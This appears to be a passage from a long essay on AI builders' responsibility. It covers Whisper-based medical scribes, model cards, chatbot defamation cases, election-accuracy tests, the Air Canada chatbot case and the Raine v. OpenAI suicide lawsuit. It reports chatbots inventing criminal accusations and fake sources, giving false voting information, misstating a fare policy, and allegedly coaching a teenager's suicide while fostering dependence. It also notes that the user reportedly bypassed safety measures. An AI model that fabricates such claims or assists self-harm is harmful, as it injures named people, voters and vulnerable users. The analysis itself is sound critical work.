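Word error rate, the usual accuracy score for transcription, would barely reflect any of this. It is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words spoken. Ten invented words in a 1,000-word consultation raise it by one percentage point, whether they include "thank you for watching" or the name of a drug the patient never took.

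### Nabla and the deleted recordings

In October 2024 the Associated Press published an investigation by Burke and Schellmann (2024), *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. They reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based scribe from Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits. Schellmann also co-wrote the study *Careless Whisper*, and the Pulitzer Center helped pay for both the study and the article, so the two are not independent.

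The article includes some much higher rates, including one from a University of Michigan researcher who found hallucinations in eight of every ten public meeting transcripts he inspected. This is compatible with a rate of 1.2% per ten-second segment, because a meeting contains many segments. If errors were independent, a 15-minute consultation of 90 segments would have about a 66% chance of containing at least one, and an hour-long meeting about 99%. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both numbers. Burke and Schellmann did not identify a patient injured by an invented sentence, and they noted that confidentiality makes the effects on patients hard to trace.

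Nabla (2024) replied two days later that it did not use Whisper unmodified. It had spent three years and $5 million training its own version on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Its software also splits each draft note into separate facts and uses a language model to search the transcript and the patient's context for proof of each one. Doctors then review the note.

In a follow-up, *Assessing the reliability of Nabla’s speech-to-text engine*, Raison and Humeau ran the 187 problem segments through Nabla's model and found no hallucinations. This is decent evidence that retraining removed these particular faults, but weak evidence about other faults, because the researchers had chosen the segments for Whisper's mistakes. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies also produced no hallucinations on them. A better test would use new medical recordings, chosen without regard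 to where Whisper fails.

The fact-checking step compares the note with the transcript, so it can catch something the note-writing software made up, but not something the transcription software made up. Only the recording could reveal that kind of error, and Nabla erased recordings by default. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

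Suppose a doctor asks a patient about blood thinners, the patient hesitates, and the software fills the pause with "I stopped those in March." The sentence is plausible, so the doctor assumes the patient said it. She could check it against the audio in ten seconds, if she has the audio. Otherwise she has to rely on her memory, which may be good enough straight after the visit, but a colleague who opens the file next year will have no way to check. The Kansas court had the same problem because nobody had saved what the trooper's translation app displayed.

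Deleting the audio also makes it hard to measure the error rate, since a hospital can't check a random sample of old notes against the recordings. Nabla wrote that hallucination "has never been reported as a significant issue" in nine million visits, but its users could report only the errors they noticed.

There is a case for deleting the audio, because recordings of medical conversations are intimate and a leak could do serious damage. Doctors kept no recordings before AI scribes existed, but they also had no software adding sentences to what they had heard. Nabla lets a clinician store a visit's audio if the employer allows it and the patient consents, but someone has to choose this before knowing whether the transcript is wrong. A better compromise would probably be to keep every recording for a few weeks, with the patient's consent, and audit a sample before deletion.

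### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later tests cover complete AI scribes, most of which do not disclose which speech model they use. Ontario's government gave simulated consultations to companies that wanted to sell scribes to the province's doctors. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports that 60% of the 20 approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that 45% of them fabricated content.

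These percentages count products that made such a mistake at least once, so they do not measure how many notes will be wrong. The companies also produced the notes without the evaluators watching and could have submitted their best attempts. A consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) objected that the evaluation was several years old and that better systems had replaced those tested. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Current tools may well be better, but a hospital would need a new test to know.

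A Veterans Health Administration study gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The largest gap was 23 points out of 50, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The clinicians presumably had no patients waiting, so the gap could be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

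An AI scribe can also add false information to a note when the transcript is perfect, because a language model writes the note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. They found that 1.47% were hallucinated, and that 44% of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%.

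*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a heart clinic whose scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, which is an easy error to catch. But a tired doctor could easily sign another of its drafts, which said "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described an earlier cancer. The clinic also spent about 30% less time on documentation and had more eye contact with patients, which explains why doctors want scribes despite the errors.

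Averages can also hide which patients a tool fails. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six services on speech from people with aphasia. Whisper came third for the mildest type and last for the most severe. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the ranking may have changed. A stroke ward should still ask for results on speech from patients like its own.

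### Who reads a model card

Model cards were meant to prevent this sort of mismatch between a model and its use. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed these one- or two-page documents in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The section on intended use covers primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses, the last inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One example of an out-of-scope use is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". On a translator's card, that restriction would have excluded the one-word greeting from 2017.

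Mitchell and colleagues hoped that developers, organisations buying software, policymakers and people affected by a model would all read model cards. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. That seems right for Whisper, whose card sits on a website for developers. A patient would have to know which model the scribe used before she could look it up.

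Even a developer who reads the model card may find no binding limits on use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that nearly all had a card but only 106 had a use policy. They argue that a card can inform people but cannot divide responsibility between a model's first builder and those who build on it.

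### Meta's translation model

Meta's NLLB-200 translates among 200 languages, many of which have little text online. The model card for *nllb-200-3.3B* is blunter than Whisper's. It describes a research model "not released for production deployment" and excludes medical text, legal text and whole-document translation.

Other developers have adapted and redistributed it anyway:

- Microsoft offers a smaller version in its catalogue of models for business customers. The entry, Microsoft's *facebook-nllb-200-distilled-600m*, gives its status as "Generally available" and refers readers to the card for the limitations.
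- JaydeepGupta, in *nllb-finetuned*, trained a version further on Europat, a collection of patent texts. Patents are about as specialised as text gets.
- The developer of *NLLB FINETUNIG* on Hugging Face, a version for Malayalam, recommends human review for medical and legal content. Meta had excluded both.

None of this proves that a hospital or court relied on NLLB-200, or that anyone was harmed. Further training may also make a model suitable for text that the original handled badly. But the Malayalam version, only one step removed from Meta's model, is recommended for a use that Meta excluded, and a clinic that finds this version first might never see Meta's wording.

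### Does the exclusion settle the matter?

A builder could argue that it has done its duty once it publishes a warning against a use. Most people who download a raw model are engineers, who can read a model card and run tests. Nabla says it trained its own model because of Whisper's "well-documented limitations," so the warning seems to have worked in that case. If builders had to answer for everything strangers did with their free models, some would stop releasing them, and speakers of languages that commercial translators neglect would lose the most.

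*Building Trust* (2024) goes further and suggests that cards exclude known issues that the builder has "no intent or ability to resolve". Inability is a fair excuse, but lack of intent is a much worse one, because it would let a builder avoid responsibility for a fixable fault by announcing that it won't fix it.

OpenAI concedes in Whisper's model card that after release it is impossible to restrict access to only "intended" uses. This is honest, but it also means OpenAI expected people to ignore its warning. OpenAI also licensed the uses it advised against, since it released Whisper under Apache 2.0, and Chae and colleagues find that such a licence leaves no legal room for limits on use. Meta chose a non-commercial licence for *nllb-200-distilled-600M*, which gives it grounds to object to a paid product, though not necessarily to use by a charity clinic.

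The wording of OpenAI's warning was also easy to get around, because a company can say that its product only takes notes and that the doctor makes the decisions. According to Burke and Schellmann, OpenAI promoted Whisper as approaching "human level robustness and accuracy", which fits poorly with a warning against using it for demanding work.

OpenAI kept control of the model in some cases, because it also runs Whisper on its own servers for paying customers. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* names one, Hint Health, which used this service to transcribe patient consultations. OpenAI could have asked such customers what they were building, and refused to serve them or imposed conditions.

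Publishing an exclusion is a form of warning, which is one of a builder's six duties. OpenAI could also have tested Whisper on silence before release, published the result and made the default settings suppress text when nobody is speaking. The December 2023 results indicate that part of the fault was fixable. Aparin and colleagues later cut large-v3's hallucination rate on their non-speech clips from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

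### When a second company makes the product

Transcribing medical visits was at best a doubtful use of OpenAI's Whisper, but it is the intended use of Nabla's scribe. A hospital that buys the scribe is using it as advertised, and can hardly be blamed for ignoring a warning about Whisper, a component it may never have heard of.

Most of the duties that depend on the setting therefore pass to Nabla. It knows that the speakers are doctors and patients, so it can test on consultations, warn clinicians about pauses and track the corrections they make. EU law has a separate rule for companies that change a system's purpose. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter from a health-sector security group, points out that models like Whisper are designed for others to build on, and that Nabla's product doesn't necessarily share Whisper's flaws. That is true, but Nabla is responsible for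 showing that its product avoids them.

OpenAI still has the duties that depend on knowing how the model was made. It trained large-v3 partly on four million hours of audio that an earlier Whisper model had transcribed, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that other developers have trained models on Whisper's output too. A company whose model picks up odd behavior this way may be unable to trace it.

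Some companies pass the model on with few changes but a weaker warning. Microsoft's catalogue entry for *openai-whisper-large* says to use it "with caution in high-risk domains", whereas OpenAI had recommended against such use. ChatGPT wrote the summary for a smaller version, Microsoft's *openai-whisper-tiny-generic-cpu*. NVIDIA calls its version "ready for commercial use" and says that whoever downloads it assumes the risk of any harm. A company that invites businesses to use a model should share responsibility for those uses, even if it changed only how the model is packaged.

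The doctor is at the end of this chain. CP24 (2026) reported that after the Ontario audit, the minister responsible for procurement stressed that doctors make the final decisions. But Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note, and the auditor recommended that it should. England's health service has told hospitals to use only scribes registered with the regulator as medical devices, which puts some of the burden back on the vendor. If the vendor erases the recording, even a doctor who checks every note can check it only against her memory.

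## False statements about real people: Gemma and Walters v. OpenAI

When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, that person is usually an affected third party, because someone else typed the question and read the answer. Defamation law covers most such cases. In general, the claimant has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to somebody else, and that it damaged their reputation. American law also requires proof that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

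Google and OpenAI have responded differently to complaints about false statements their models made about real people. Google said its model Gemma was for developers and that ordinary people should not have been asking it questions, much as OpenAI's model card for Whisper had advised against high-risk uses. When a radio host sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, the company argued that its warnings would have kept a reasonable reader from believing the output.

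### Gemma in AI Studio

Google makes the Gemma family of models for developers, but until the end of October 2025, people could also chat with Gemma in AI Studio, a Google website for trying out models. A user asked it whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape. According to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*, Gemma produced a detailed and entirely false story, with links to articles that did not exist. Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that no one had ever made such an accusation. She called the output "an act of defamation produced and distributed by a Google-owned AI model", and also raised it at a Senate hearing.

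Google responded on X on 31 October, writing that it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions and that it "never intended this to be a consumer tool". Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available through the API, which lets a developer's own software send requests to the model. In reply to VentureBeat, Blackburn's office repeated her demand that AI companies shut their models down "until you can control it".

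Google also pointed out that users of AI Studio had to attest that they were developers. This works only if people answer truthfully, and VentureBeat notes that non-developers could still get in. AI Studio was also easier for beginners to use than Google's other platform for developers. Google's later terms excluded consumer use, which makes the rule clearer but still relies on users to follow it. Blackburn had not attested to anything, and the terms do little to protect her if someone breaks them and reads a false accusation against her.

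Google's defence has some merit. Gemma lacked the search tools that Google gives its consumer models, and few companies would release small research models if each one had to be accurate about every public figure. But Google gave this one a chat window, where people could be expected to ask it questions. A builder that expects non-developers to use a model can also train it to decline questions about whether a named person has committed a crime. Google acted quickly once a senator complained, and removing the chat window probably stopped most casual use. The removal didn't affect copies that developers had already downloaded, or products built through the API, whose users may never learn that they are using Gemma.

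### Developer access in an election test

A related argument came up a year later, before the November 2026 US midterms. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions about 63 close races, using wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample contained a wrong or outdated fact. By her count, 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

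Anthropic replied that part of the testing had gone through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). This is plausible. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* describes a banner that sends users to a nonpartisan voting site, and a web search that finds information newer than the model's training data. People using the developer interface would not see the banner, and would get search results only if they had switched search on. But the nonprofit told NPR that it got similar results on Claude's ordinary website, and if so, the choice of interface explains little of the error rate.

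Google said that real people had used the wrong tool, while Anthropic questioned whether the testers had seen what voters see. That question is fair to ask about any test, but results from a developer interface still matter because other companies build products on it, and a voter who uses one of those products may get neither the banner nor the search.

Two other tests also found frequent errors. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could have misled voters in ways that affected their ability to vote. One chatbot twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late. For the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots prepare guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.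 Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office, a false but fairly harmless statement about real people. The chatbots often cited inaccurate websites that appeared to have been written with AI, so adding search can also introduce new errors.

Gardner reports that 32% of answers to Spanish voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal is better than a wrong date, but the voter still doesn't get an answer. All three tests count bad answers but cannot measure how many people acted on one.

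### The three grounds in Walters

Mark Walters hosts a radio show on gun rights with an audience of more than a million. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group both men were associated with. According to Inforrm, after several failed attempts ChatGPT produced a summary that accused Walters of embezzlement. It had made up the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court granted the company summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the undisputed evidence left nothing for a jury to resolve.

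The law professor Goldman quotes the ruling at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The court gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own to defeat the claim.

- Meaning: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters.
- Fault: Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, so he could not show negligence. As a public figure he also needed actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination, and Walters did not rebut him.
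- Damages: Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. He could not get punitive damages because he had never made the necessary request for a retraction.

Walters had argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it would sometimes make things up. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. That seems right when a builder knows only that some errors will occur, since any newspaper also knows that it will print some mistakes. But a builder may also know that its model invents accusations when asked to summarize a document it cannot read, and it could then test for that failure and reduce it. Walters brought no evidence of this kind.

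Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He also doubts that industry practice is a good measure of care, because OpenAI is large enough to set the practice a court judges it by.

### A reader who does not know

Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and he had seen repeated warnings about it. He also knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, and the accusation seemed suspicious to him. Within about 90 minutes he had established that it was false. The court relied on what he knew when it held that the output did not communicate a defamatory meaning. Damages were also hard to imagine, because the only reader who had seen the accusation against Walters had rejected it.

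Suppose instead that a landlord asks a chatbot about Ana, who wants to rent his flat, and it generates a false claim that she was convicted of fraud. The landlord has never caught a chatbot making something up and no longer notices the disclaimer under the answers, so he believes the claim and lets the flat to someone else.

In Ana's case, the reasoning about meaning would be much weaker, because the Georgia court tied it to a user "like Riehl". Another court could still decide that the disclaimer is enough by itself, which Goldman observes would make suits of this kind pointless. Ana can also show a loss, which Walters could not, if she finds out why the landlord turned her down. But the reasoning about fault doesn't depend on what the reader believes. As a private person, Ana would need to prove only negligence, but she would still need evidence of what a careful builder would have done.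 So the reasoning about fault might protect OpenAI even against someone who was badly harmed, although people usually remember the ruling for its reasoning about meaning.

Inforrm, a British media-law blog, expects that as people come to trust chatbots, it will become harder to assume that users doubt them. A claimant in England and Wales must show serious harm to reputation. Walters would probably have lost there too, because the only person who read the accusation against him did not believe it. Ana's landlord did believe the accusation against her, but one reader may still be too few to show serious harm.

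### Whether warnings change what people believe

The Georgia court assumed that warnings make a reasonable person doubtful. Experiments offer some support for this, though the effect depends on the kind of warning.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. People who saw a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's level of confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

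The wording of the doubt also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Even with first-person doubt, people still accepted some wrong answers.

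Both experiments tested expressions of doubt attached to individual answers, while most chatbots show the same disclaimer under every answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three measures, including a disclaimer, on 400 people working on logic problems and numerical estimates. The measures reduced overreliance but generally did not help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

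A disclaimer on every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five answers in every 100 are wrong. If all 100 carry the same disclaimer, a reader still faces a 5% chance of error on each one. Now suppose the builder marks only doubtful answers, including three of the five wrong ones and ten of the 95 right ones. Three of the 13 marked answers are then wrong (23%), compared with two of the 87 unmarked ones (about 2%), so the reader knows to check the marked answers first. Some dangerous answers would still go unmarked, because real models can be confident about something false.

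None of the three experiments asked people to judge an accusation against a named person. Doubt may protect such a person less than it protects someone answering a medical question. A landlord who sees only a one-in-five chance that Ana is a fraudster may still prefer the next applicant, so a warning could greatly lower his belief in the accusation without helping her.

### The Air Canada chatbot

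In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024, the reader did believe a chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its answer, he could apply within 90 days of the date the airline issued his ticket. But Air Canada did not give the reduced fare after travel, as a page linked from the answer explained. The airline refused his claim, and he took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

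Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was right and another wrong. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

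Moffatt v. Air Canada does not conflict with Walters, because Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not defamation. Moffatt, a customer, lost money because he relied on what a company told him about its own fares. Air Canada knew those fares and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them, whereas OpenAI could not have prepared a correct answer about every person a user might mention. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation, so the tribunal could see what the chatbot had told him, unlike the Kansas court, which could not tell what the trooper's translation app had displayed.

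The outcome is still a problem for builders that rely on disclaimers. Air Canada's correct policy was one click away. That is a more useful safeguard than a general notice that mistakes are possible, but the tribunal thought the customer did not have to click.

### Starbuck, Wolf River and Keene

Several people and companies have since sued Google with stronger facts than Walters had. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 over an AI Overview, the machine-written summary Google displays above its search results. The company says the summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, it will have shown that readers believed the statement and acted on it, which Walters could not show. It may also need to prove only negligence if the court does not treat it as a public figure.

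The most detailed American ruling of 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), came in a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. The ruling sets out his allegations. In December 2023 he complained publicly that Google's chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist and, when asked, had argued for his execution. A Google employee contacted him that day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His written complaints reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The lawsuit concerns 22 later outputs, which included invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not contend that any of these outputs are true.

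On 24 July 2026 Adams, a judge of the Delaware Superior Court, refused to dismiss the case. Google had cited *Walters*, but she found that it did not help the company at this stage. The Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, so it knew which warnings Riehl had seen. Adams had no evidence about which disclaimers Google had shown to whom, and she declined to assume that they had worked. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief might have mattered less there.

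Starbuck's earlier complaints could be his best evidence. Walters had nothing to show that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false, whereas Starbuck says he told Google about the falsehoods and they continued. Adams did not have his letters before her, but she considered it possible that they listed the same statements, reached the people responsible and led to no action, which would support a finding of actual malice. Starbuck needed only to show that success was possible, not probable, but he will have to prove these facts later. Google accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

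Other parts of his case are much weaker. Starbuck relies on outputs from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against people like him. Google objected that he cannot claim the software habitually produces falsehoods and also trust what it produces about itself. Adams would not rule these outputs out before seeing evidence, but Google is very probably right. A chatbot generates text about itself in the same way as it generates text about Starbuck, and it normally has no access to data on who has read its outputs. Anyone who takes such text as proof is misreading it, much as the officers misread "hurt them".

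Starbuck's complaint, filed on 22 October 2025, named Gemma among Google's AI tools. Nine days later, Google announced that it had "now seen" reports of non-developers using the model. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had previously sued Meta because its chatbot falsely placed him at the Capitol riot of January 2021, and that he later dropped that case.

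James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative whose story the television series *Black Bird* dramatised, is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews. He alleges that the overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). His amended October complaint alleges that false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them.

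Google had argued in January that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking an AI Overview as fact, according to Mealey's, in *Google* (2026). That argument is much broader than OpenAI's in *Walters*, which concerned one journalist who distrusted the tool and checked its output. Google's claim covers everyone who uses its search engine, many of whom presumably go there to look up facts.

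### The Munich ruling

A German court has already rejected a version of that argument. On 28 May, the regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) ruled in favour of a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with a "yes", described subscription traps and advised readers on what to do. It connected the publishers with companies they had no ties to. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first article cited did not mention the publishers.

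The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, not a list of other people's. Google argued that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that a statement's author is responsible for it even if readers could discover that it is false. They compared people who read only an overview with people who read only a newspaper's front page. They also noted that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everybody treated it as unreliable and opened every link. This is a strong reply to the disclaimer defence, because a summary is meant to save people from reading the sources.

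The judges found nothing in the overview to indicate that its content might be unreliable, so they did not have to decide what difference a prominent warning would have made. They granted only an interim injunction, which forbids Google to repeat the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law allows such an order whether or not the defendant was at fault, so the publishers did not have to prove carelessness, which Walters had failed to do, but they received no damages. Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that Google will appeal.

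Four days later a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case, where Google's AI texts had pointed users to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) that the court saw these texts as search information rather than Google's own advertising, partly because each statement linked to a matching search result. Another firm, Grünecker, writes in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that the two courts hold markedly different views of what a search engine does. SKW Schwarz thinks the rulings are not necessarily contradictory. That seems the better reading, because the Berlin texts stayed close to their sources, while the Munich overview added an accusation that its sources did not contain.

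The most practical part of the Munich ruling for builders concerns complaints. The publishers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Google argued that it had to act only on obvious violations. The judges disagreed, because Google could compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. They added that under the rule Google argued for, the publishers might have had nobody to hold responsible, since the linked websites had never made the accusation.

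By the time of the ruling, new overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts. The court still granted the injunction, because nothing guaranteed that the software would not produce the old text again. Google could automatically compare an overview with the search results before displaying it, at least when the text accuses a named person or company of wrongdoing. This check would miss some false accusations and block some true ones. Gemma had no search results to compare with, but even checking whether the cited articles existed would have exposed the story about Blackburn as false.

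## Raine v. OpenAI and the defence that the user misused the product

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Walters had never typed a word to the chatbot that accused him of embezzlement, but Adam Raine was the user, and OpenAI's answer to the suit partly blames the way he used its product. The case therefore tests whether a builder can rely on a rule against some use when it had good reason to expect that people would break the rule. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

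### What each side alleges

The parents allege that their son became psychologically dependent on ChatGPT, that it discouraged him from seeking mental health help, and that it coached him in planning his death (Euronews, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become, but that the company let them continue because it put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). Another allegation is that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In the complaint, the family's lawyers call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). No court has decided whether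 any of these allegations are true.

The parents' main claims are strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The first two each cover defective design and failure to warn. Under strict liability, a maker can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful.

In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that, to the extent anyone could attribute the death to a "cause", the cause was Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, which relies on other outlets' reading of the filing, OpenAI accuses him of breaking three rules: minors need a parent's permission, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may bypass its safety measures. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before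 suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI also pointed to an FAQ page that warns users not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it.

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statement that a full reading of the chats supports this, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI says he told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

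Outsiders cannot check either account. The Decoder reports that OpenAI accuses the parents of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI's own filing also quotes selected chats. The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Either side could use the figure of more than 100 referrals. It suggests that a safeguard was at least partly working and that OpenAI had not ignored the danger. But it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected signs of a crisis in one person, which makes it hard to call the use unforeseeable. If the allegation about detection is true, the dispute is more about how OpenAI responded to those signs than about what it could foresee.

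### When misuse is a defence

In American product law, a maker generally has to design for reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. Chair makers know that people stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs. If a chair collapses when someone does this, its maker cannot escape liability by pointing out that chairs are for sitting on. The maker would have a much better defence if the use were hard to foresee, such as riding the chair as a sledge.

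Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the maker proves that it was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. Since a 1978 decision, California juries have been able to divide fault between a maker and a careless user even under strict liability, so a user who bears 30% of the fault loses 30% of the award.

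Only one of the five labels in OpenAI's answer, "unforeseeable", fits the complete defence. The other four describe a use that OpenAI did not want or had forbidden. They may matter when a jury divides the blame, but a rule against a use is often evidence that the maker expected it. OpenAI presumably prohibited bypassing safeguards in its terms because people were trying to do it.

The rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is an especially weak basis for blaming the user, because the people most likely to break it are in a crisis and the safeguards exist to protect them. The rule that minors need a parent's consent is a somewhat stronger basis, since a company can't watch every household. But OpenAI let people open accounts without proof of that consent, even though it could expect many 16-year-olds not to ask their parents.

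OpenAI's causation argument is separate from these rules. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant caused the mental state that led to it or had a duty to prevent it. California courts also ask whether the product was a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only one. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would therefore not automatically defeat the claim. They would, however, make it harder for his parents to prove that a safer chatbot would have changed the outcome, which may be a bigger obstacle than the misuse defence.

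### How much OpenAI knew about emotional support

OpenAI advertises ChatGPT for general use, and people talk to it about their problems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, estimated that 1.9% of messages on consumer accounts were about relationships and personal reflection. At about 2.5 billion messages a day, that is nearly 50 million daily. The study left out users who gave their age as under 18, so it doesn't measure how often teenagers do this.

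In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That August, it had reported over 700 million weekly users, according to the plaintiffs' petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Together, these figures imply more than a million such people a week.

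OpenAI published this estimate six months after the death, so it can't establish what the company knew in April 2025. Some of its other publications are earlier:

- In August 2024, its safety report on GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, discussed the risk that users would become emotionally reliant on the model, and proposed further study.
- In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of emotional use. They found strong emotional engagement in only a small share of conversations. In a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, those who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, although heavy use need not have been the cause.
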